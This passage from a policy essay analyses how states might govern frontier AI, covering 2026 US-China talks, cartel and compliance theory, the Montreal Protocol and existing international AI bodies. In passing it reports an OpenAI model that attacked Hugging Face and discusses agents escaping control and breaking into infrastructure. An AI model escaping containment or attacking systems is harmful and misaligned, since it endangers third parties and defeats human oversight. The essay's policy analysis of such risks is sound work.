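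Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted the accord partly to shift the cost of stricter rules onto foreign banks. A standard can spread for such reasons and still reduce risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, including many that had not helped write it. But banks learned to hold risky assets in forms that required little capital, and the rules did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

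The United States and Britain could start this way because they were allies, wanted similar rules and controlled markets that others needed. The United States and China are rivals, and their leading developers can do without customers in the other country more easily than a global bank could do without access to New York. If the two did agree on a test, however, other countries might adopt it because most of the models used there would already have passed it.

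### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the next talks in New York on 20 September. Beforehand, Bessent said he wanted to avoid shared risks and expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). The same week, China's foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned against spreading panic.

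Afterwards Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped they could agree on the main dangers, such as agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Chinese state media gave a less specific account. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

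On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text had "AI". Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he also said that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others. He put the American lead at one to two years, while most outside estimates are about six months.

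Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a more ambitious agenda after speaking to someone involved on the Chinese side. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, as reproduced by Wallstreetcn, says the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk. They should then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share and, notably, what happens if it fails to do so. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice. Its proposal was commentary, not an official Chinese offer.

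In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. He cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the United States extended its chip controls to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

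Leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November adopted a general statement and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Xi called for closer cooperation on AI at the summit, while Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

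The two presidents met separately on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions no new rule. The White House did not immediately publish its own account. But Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

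No written statement from the talks included this military commitment, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only human control in general. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more operations than that agreement, but nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump said that minimal safeguards would be a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

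Officials planned to hold the next round of the US-China AI dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Shortly before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Doing so would bring the talks closer to a safety standard.

### What a cartel would still need

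By the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other about AI incidents, but not to any rules for developers. They had not publicly defined what counted as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The public statements also left open who would staff the warning channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

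The channel depends on each country to report its own incidents, so it cannot expose a government or company that stays silent. It could still make other forms of monitoring more useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, imagines AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Without a quick explanation, the victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack.

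In the earlier example with countries A and B, suppose such explanations reduced false alarms from 10% of periods to 2%, while the chance of detecting a cheat stayed at 60%. Punishments could then be one period shorter, and the countries would spend about 6% of their time punishing each other instead of 29%. But a country that cheated could use the channel to pass off a deliberate act as an accident, so the channel would help only if the other side could check at least some of the explanations.

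Both countries can punish a breach. The United States can withhold chips, and China can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension of a Chinese ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules.

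These are poor penalties for breaking an AI standard because both governments already use them for other purposes. China might not recognise another chip restriction as punishment for a failed safety test. The United States might hesitate to impose one if doing so could end the trade truce, which the two countries had extended to 10 January 2027. A better penalty would be small, reversible and clearly tied to the breach, such as temporarily barring the offending developer from selling its newest model in the other country. Since each country's leading developers sell little in the other, governments elsewhere would probably have to impose the same ban.

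Open-weight models make it especially hard to keep out entrants. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could refuse to sell a reactor, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. China would have to restrain its own companies, whose free models win them users abroad, before it could help restrain anyone else. In return, it might reasonably demand that the United States ease its chip controls or limit its closed models.

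An agreement not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability would be relatively easy to check. It could make a difference even if other countries stayed out, since few developers elsewhere are close to the frontier. But a later entrant would need only one published model to build on. The members would also have to adjust the threshold as attackers and defenders improved, and Levenstein and Suslow found that business cartels often struggle with such changes.

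In Drezner's terms, the two powers seem close enough on incident warnings to produce a real standard, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. They still disagree on limits to development, so they are more likely to produce rival standards or a sham one there. The understanding on military AI has some features of a sham, since neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It may still be a first step, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also began as a draft with its article on inspections left blank.

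### The dispute over copying

American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has an interest in publicizing them because it wants tighter controls on its competitors. Developers also commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It is less clear when distilling a competitor's model breaks the law and when it breaks only the competitor's terms of service.

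The dispute over distillation makes each part of a cartel harder to achieve. American officials may see copying as cheating even if an agreement never mentions it, while Chinese officials may see efforts to stop it as another attempt to hold China back. The dispute also gives American developers another reason to refuse Chinese testers deep access to their models. Because distillation makes catching up cheaper, companies in other countries could use it to enter the market. The two governments could agree to treat large-scale copying as a breach, but China would first have to accept that its companies were doing it.

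### If either power would rather win

A cartel appeals to companies that can expect a good profit from sharing the market, but much less to a company that expects to drive its rivals out of business. Trump says the United States has a wide lead and will keep it. According to TechRadar, Bessent argued that American laboratories must preserve their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

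However, confidence in a lead can make talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A government that expects an agreement to lapse on a known date has less reason to give anything up for it.

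*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for rival states to restrain each other without any agreement. It argues that if a state were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage its projects. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. If every power expects this, none should try to pull far ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that the major powers are already in it. It suggests making the situation more stable by building data centres away from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response.

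In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a state cannot be sure that sabotage would stop a rival's project for long, and an attack on data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the point at which a rival should act is too vague. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. With AI, a government would have to recognise that a training run was about to produce a dangerous lead, which even the developer may not know.

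Threats of sabotage would also encourage both sides to hide and disperse their data centres, making ordinary verification harder. At best, the threats might deter an open attempt at dominance. They would not make a developer report an incident, secure its weights or test a model before release, because no government would plausibly bomb a data centre over a missing report.

### States outside the cartel

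Most countries had no part in the American-Chinese talks, though an accident or attack could affect them too. The three-way meeting after the Shenzhen talks added to worries about this. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a peace declaration that contained no new arms control commitments, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, read it mainly as an attempt by the three leaders to shield themselves from courts, treaties and weaker states. Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* reported that smaller Asia-Pacific countries feared the major powers would overlook their interests.

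This exclusion may weaken enforcement as well as being unfair. The United States and China lead in building frontier models, but Drezner measures a state's power by the size of its market, which would make the European Union a necessary member too. If the EU kept buying from a developer that the other two had shut out, the penalty would lose much of its force. A large country can also stay outside a regime for decades and eventually obtain an exemption, as India did with its nuclear programme.

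More members would make a cartel harder to run, since each would want a say in the rules and assurance that the others were complying. In the 1960s the superpowers dealt with this by drafting most of the rules themselves, then offering other countries civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Countries without leading AI developers might ask for early warnings about dangerous models, help defending hospitals and power grids, and a limit on what the two AI powers may build. They are unlikely to get that limit from a dialogue they are not part of.

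## Rules kept by general consent

States outside a great-power cartel can still agree on rules among themselves. Countries already keep most international rules without a cartel or hegemon enforcing them. For example, they deliver one another's mail and accept one another's passports almost without exception. But they give up little by keeping those rules, while countries that build AI models could lose a good deal under a standard that held back profitable ones.

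### Why states obey rules that nobody forces on them

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gave three reasons why a state might obey a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. A coerced state fears punishment by someone stronger. A self-interested state calculates that it gains more by following the rule than by breaking it. A state that considers the rule legitimate believes it ought to obey, either because it agrees with the rule or because it accepts the process that produced it. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road, with no police in sight, probably does so because the rule seems legitimate.

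Coercion requires constant watching and breeds resentment, and a self-interested state reconsiders whether to comply whenever its gains change. Legitimacy takes a long time to build, but relying on it takes little effort once it exists. Hurd's main example is that strong states mostly respect their weaker neighbours' borders, which he thought fear and profit could not fully explain. Such claims are hard to prove, because a state that profits from a rule will usually also say the rule is right.

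In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that international institutions can outlast a hegemon, mainly because states that he assumed to be selfish and rational would still want them. A standing organisation makes bargaining easier because its members already have procedures and staff, and can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. It spreads information about who is complying, so members have less reason to fear that others are secretly cheating. Because the same states keep meeting, a state that breaks a promise may find it harder to get the next agreement it wants.

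Keohane's main test was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. During the oil shock of 1979, its members competed for supplies, and prices more than doubled. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies again in 1980, the agency encouraged governments and oil companies to draw on their stocks instead of buying more. Keohane thought this helped to prevent another panic, although stocks were also much fuller by then.

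Keohane considered institutions easier to maintain than to create. Founders must agree on rules and divide the costs before anyone benefits, while existing members have already paid those costs. Suppose an organisation costs each state 3 to create and 0.4 per period to run, and gives each state a benefit of 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net gain of 0.6 per period is worth 6 in total, so states will create it. If the benefit later falls to 0.6, the remaining gains are worth only 2, so states would keep the organisation they had but would not pay 3 to create a new one.

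The survival of an old institution is poor evidence that states would found a similar one today. Proposals for a frontier AI agency often cite the aviation agency ICAO, which dates from 1944, or the nuclear agency IAEA, which dates from 1957. Both had strong American support at the start.

### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that breaches usually result from vague wording, a lack of means or changed circumstances, and seldom from deliberate cheating. If so, advice and money should improve compliance more than punishment would.

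George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties require so little of states. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger punishments. States that cannot punish one another will tend to sign shallow agreements and then keep them.

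Suppose two countries each decide how strictly to restrain their developers. Restraint at level x costs a country x² and is worth 4x to the other. If both choose level 1, each gains 4 and pays 1, so it is 3 better off. Level 2 is the best they can do together and leaves each 4 better off. By the earlier formula, the agreement holds if δ^L is at least x/4, where δ is the discount factor and L is the number of periods before the other side notices cheating. Level 1 needs a δ^L of at least 0.25, and level 2 needs at least 0.5. If δ is 0.8 and cheating stays hidden for five periods, δ^L is about 0.33, so the countries can sustain level 1 but not level 2. Someone who counted breaches would find none and might conclude that these countries don't need enforcement, even though both would be better off at level 2.

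The objection means that a compliance rate is useful only alongside an estimate of what states would have done anyway, but it does not prove that all treaties are shallow. Ronald Mitchell made such a comparison in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), a study of oil pollution at sea. Tanker crews widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge, because hardly anyone could see them do it. But almost all shipowners obeyed a later rule to fit new tankers with separate ballast tanks, although the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see the tanks, and a ship without them would have had trouble getting the certificates and insurance it needed to trade.

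Most of the leading frontier AI developers already publish a safety policy, so a duty to publish one would require little change from them. A duty to withhold a model that has failed a test would require much more, and perfect compliance with the first duty would be little evidence that developers would comply with this one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a demanding rule that nearly everyone accepted. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, which damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. About two dozen countries signed it in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to stop using them altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every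 member of the United Nations has since joined, and world consumption of the controlled gases has fallen by almost 99%.

Joining the Montreal Protocol was voluntary, but countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they met the treaty's limits were exempt, so the penalty was clearly tied to breaching the limits.

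In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these trade restrictions removed the advantage of free riding. Suppose complying costs a country 2, and losing trade with each member costs it 0.5. With three other members, the country is 0.5 better off outside the treaty. With five, it is 0.5 better off inside, and its joining makes membership more attractive to the next country. The treaty was to take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which protected early members from bearing the cost with too few partners.

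Money brought in the large developing countries. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of compliance through a special fund. The fund started with up to $240 million for three years, part of which depended on those two countries joining. Developing countries also had ten more years than rich ones to meet the limits.

The rule cost less than many had feared because chemical companies found substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell replacements at higher prices once its customers had to switch. The United States also had good reason to act alone, so k, in the terms used earlier, was 1. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and that Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country followed.

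James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* that the original 1987 treaty mostly wrote down cuts that countries were already prepared to make. Their argument fits the depth objection well for that treaty, but it is less convincing for the complete phase-out, which poor countries would hardly have attempted on the same schedule without the fund and the trade restrictions.

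Most of the protocol's success therefore came from self-interest, which its designers strengthened with aid and trade penalties. Consent, in Hurd's sense of legitimacy, mattered most to how the rules changed. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries can tighten the limits on gases the protocol already covers, and the decision binds even members that voted against it. States would be unlikely to give that power to a body they distrusted. A frontier AI standard would need a similar procedure because its thresholds would quickly go out of date.

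AI lacks several of the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although production had officially almost stopped. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. An undeclared training run can't be detected this way. Substitutes are also only partly available. A developer that cannot sell a dangerous model can sell one that has passed the safety test, but nothing replaces the capability that a limit on training would rule out.

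### Coalitions that work without their sponsor

Quah argues that smaller states are the most likely to rebuild international rules, because they need them most. Large countries can protect their own shipping and impose their own technical standards, but small ones get the benefits of scale only through trade and have little besides rules to protect them from stronger states. In what Quah calls a "G-minus" world, where a major power has left the international order or is undermining it, willing states would set rules in one field, admit anyone who accepts them, and avoid depending on any single member.

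His examples come from trade. After the United States withdrew from a Pacific trade agreement in 2017, the remaining members revived it as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Its 12 members now produce over 14% of world output, and China and others have applied to join. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership brings together 15 economies, including some as politically different as China, Japan and Australia. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations plays the central role in the partnership, whose members have different obligations.

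A third arrangement replaced part of an existing institution. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases. Quah (2026) reports in *Redesigning International Order for a G-Minus World* that a group of 16 members set up their own appeals procedure in 2020 and that more than 60 now take part. He recommends building future rules as separate modules, including one for AI, in which states could accept different obligations and would quickly see practical benefits. In an AI module, for example, members might accept one another's test results so that developers would not have to repeat tests in every country.

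Quah also cites growth in trade among the members. Japan's goods trade with the rest of the CPTPP rose by over half between 2019 and 2024. But trade might have grown without the agreement, so this does not show how much the agreement contributed. The agreement does offer a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI reaches everyone.

The appeals procedure also settles disputes only between states that have joined it, and the United States has not. World trade can continue without one large member, but a frontier AI standard that left out the United States would miss most of the strongest models.

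Others hope that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Australia can uphold international rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in January 2026 for a coalition of them to do so. Quah doubts that it would last, since its members would do the work of leading while everyone shared the benefits. International Policy Digest's *The Limits of Middle Power Idealism* adds that such states have little in common beyond their rank. Sixty states joined the French and German Alliance for Multilateralism in 2019, and few people remember it. Groups with a single purpose are more promising, according to the article, which mentions AI as a possible field and the oil exporters' group OPEC as a model. However, most middle powers have no equivalent of OPEC's oil, because they own no frontier models.

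Coalitions have an advantage over universal bodies because they can start with the states that already agree, though they have to give others a reason to follow. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that many governments insist on large forums so that a few powerful states do not decide everything, but that deciding by consensus then leads to delay and deadlock.

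### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. It would certify countries, and national regulators would continue to license developers. To give countries a reason to comply, members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in producing them. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

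The plan resembles the American aviation programme, which assesses a foreign regulator instead of each airline, but an international body would make the finding and many countries would apply the penalty. A country could also lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified countries. This rule deals with a familiar weakness of sanctions, that each country would like others to bear their cost. A member that let in a banned product would gain a little trade and risk losing access to every other member's market.

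The proposal covers only civilian AI. That makes it easier for governments to accept, because inspectors would not need to see military projects. But a government could move a project under military control to avoid the standard, and a model built for the army might be as dangerous as a commercial one.

The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. In 1993 the Montreal Protocol's members decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as some electronics. A car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model would pose the same problem, because nothing in the finished car would show which model the engineers had used. A ban on selling the AI service itself would be more practical, though it would not stop users from downloading an open-weight model.

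If the United States and the European Union founded such an organisation, most other countries would have strong reasons to seek certification, so the standard could spread well beyond the great powers. But if only smaller states founded it, they would probably lose more by banning American goods than the United States would. The plan would therefore be difficult to start without at least one of the largest markets.

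### What a state without a frontier developer can offer or withhold

Most countries can offer AI developers access to customers. Suppose that a developer earns 2% of its revenue in each of ten countries, and that meeting their common safety test would cost it 7% of its revenue. If three or fewer countries demand the test, the developer will leave their markets, losing at most 6%. If four demand it, leaving would lose the developer 8%, so it will comply. Each of the four governments has to trust the others to keep the requirement, because if one drops it, the other three lose the product and gain nothing. The developer could try to break up the group by offering one member a discount or a new data centre.

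A few countries control parts of the AI chip supply chain that are hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Together these countries could refuse to supply developers that ignored a standard. Doing so against American wishes would be hard, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence and ASML's machines contain American technology. Countries with cheap electricity have less influence. They could require developers to admit inspectors as a condition of building data centres, but developers could build elsewhere.

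Technical skill is another asset, and Britain has invested the most in it. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April without releasing it to the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test its safety. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

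The institute can give developers useful criticism and a credible verdict, and give other governments evidence they could not produce themselves. It has little to threaten developers with, because they grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

India is in nearly the opposite position, with a very large market but little testing capacity. Its government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warns that without a working institute, the country will have to accept standards written by others and will be unable to check whether models meet them. A coalition that included both countries could combine India's market with Britain's ability to test models.

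Small states can also weaken a standard by staying out of it. A country with no developers to restrain loses little by refusing to sign, and it might attract companies that want looser rules, as some countries attract foreign shipowners. To persuade such a country to join, a coalition would have to make membership worth more than that business.

### What states have agreed on so far

At the end of 2026, five international arrangements on AI rest on general consent, and none requires a developer to withhold a frontier model.

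| | Members | What members have to do | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Assess evidence; states have no duties | None |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | Open to all UN member states | Discuss AI governance | None |
| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | Take measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Scrutiny by the other parties, no fixed penalty |
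| **Network of safety institutes** | Nine countries and the European Union | Share testing methods voluntarily | None |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 founding states, led by China | Cooperate on AI; no announced duties for developers | None announced |

The UN panel first met in March 2026. In July it warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also called for independent evaluation and common standards, though Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Member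 states discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Shared evidence can still make later rules easier to agree on, as Keohane would expect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel will have authority only if governments see it as politically legitimate and scientists see it as independent. McNeil's (2026) *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* criticises the panel for urging poorer countries to adopt AI quickly while warning that a few companies control it. Poorer countries that come to depend on foreign developers for essential services will also find it harder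 to threaten those developers with exclusion.

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Greek news site Newsbeast reported in March 2026 that the signatories include the European Union, the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but a signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The European Parliament approved it the same month by 455 votes to 101, which left the final decision to the EU's member governments. North Macedonia signed in May and still had to ratify it.

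The convention is binding but weak as a frontier standard. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets states choose how to address risks from other private companies. It exempts national defence and most systems still in development, so it would have had little bearing on the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. North Macedonia's justice minister praised the flexibility it leaves to states, according to the news site Meta.mk. That flexibility probably helped attract signatures, but it also makes breaches hard to identify.

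The network of safety institutes has less legal force but more technical knowledge. It grew out of a statement that ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that such institutes should work as a single international network, with common methods for tests and incident reports. Common methods would supply the test that a standard needs, but governments would still have to add the rule and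 the consequence for breaking it.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, according to the Arabic-language site Arab48. The agreement's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. The United States did not join.

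Officially, China presents such efforts as support for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, proposed a global framework centred on the UN. Its contributors came from foreign universities and from Chinese developers including Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. But a Chinese-led organisation and a mostly Western network of institutes could also end up setting the rival standards that Drezner described, with the UN as the only place where both sides meet. The UN panel already counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), they are inconsistent and people rarely test whether they work.

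### The case against safety treaties

Some critics think that a stronger treaty would be worse than none. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that states break their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. It predicts that authoritarian states would break an AI treaty that democracies kept, so the United States would hold itself back while its rivals caught up. It also questions whether countries could agree on what "safe" means, since people disagree about it even within one country. Finally, it argues that checking compliance would require deep access to models and data, which companies and governments would refuse to give.

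The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the programme, and the other members could do little about their suspicions.

The argument is weaker against a narrow standard. Governments can agree that a model under test should not be able to reach the internet even if they disagree about fairness or free speech. McBride and Thierer also assume a treaty would bind the United States whatever its rivals did, but a treaty can let members suspend their obligations once another has cheated. Whether that protects them depends on how soon they notice the cheating. The critics' argument is stronger here, because rivals cannot yet verify most of what happens inside a developer. Access has improved somewhat since they wrote. They pointed out that companies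 had refused to give the first safety institutes early access. By 2026 several developers were voluntarily giving it to the British institute, though none of them has given it to a rival state.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Consent may come more easily after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, China cannot accept outside access to confidential models, and other countries worry more about falling behind. Rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore.

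Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened the rules on bank capital. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led several countries to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The COVID-19 pandemic did more damage than either but produced few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, trusted experts already work in the field, and existing institutions can take on the task. Governments disputed the origin of the COVID-19 virus and blamed one another. Three cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matter most.

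The Hugging Face attack met only some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and outside researchers confirmed much of what had happened. But an American company's models had attacked another company, and no government suffered a serious loss. Talks, a warning channel and a voluntary American accord followed the attack, but no binding international rule did. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner had said that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

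Because political attention fades quickly, the Chatham House paper recommends drafting treaties in advance. States would settle the main obligations and leave details that depend on the crisis until later. The United States had a draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that often replaced CFCs, ready years before the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to reduce them in 2016. No sudden disaster prompted that agreement, so it shows that a ready draft is useful but not that a crisis is necessary. The original protocol also partly counts against the need for a crisis. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they had not proved its cause when governments signed.

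The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 fits the argument better. The Soviet government kept silent until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping countries that suffer them. They moved quickly partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalty for an unsafe plant. An AI disaster might likewise soon produce a duty to report incidents, but a duty to withhold dangerous models would still not come until states were willing to enforce it.

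## Common practice without an agreement

Many shared rules developed without a treaty or a disaster. English became the main language of science this way, and most keyboards share a layout because typists had already learned it. Such emergent coordination can arise through convention, overlapping authorities that learn from one another, or the influence of a large market.

### Conventions

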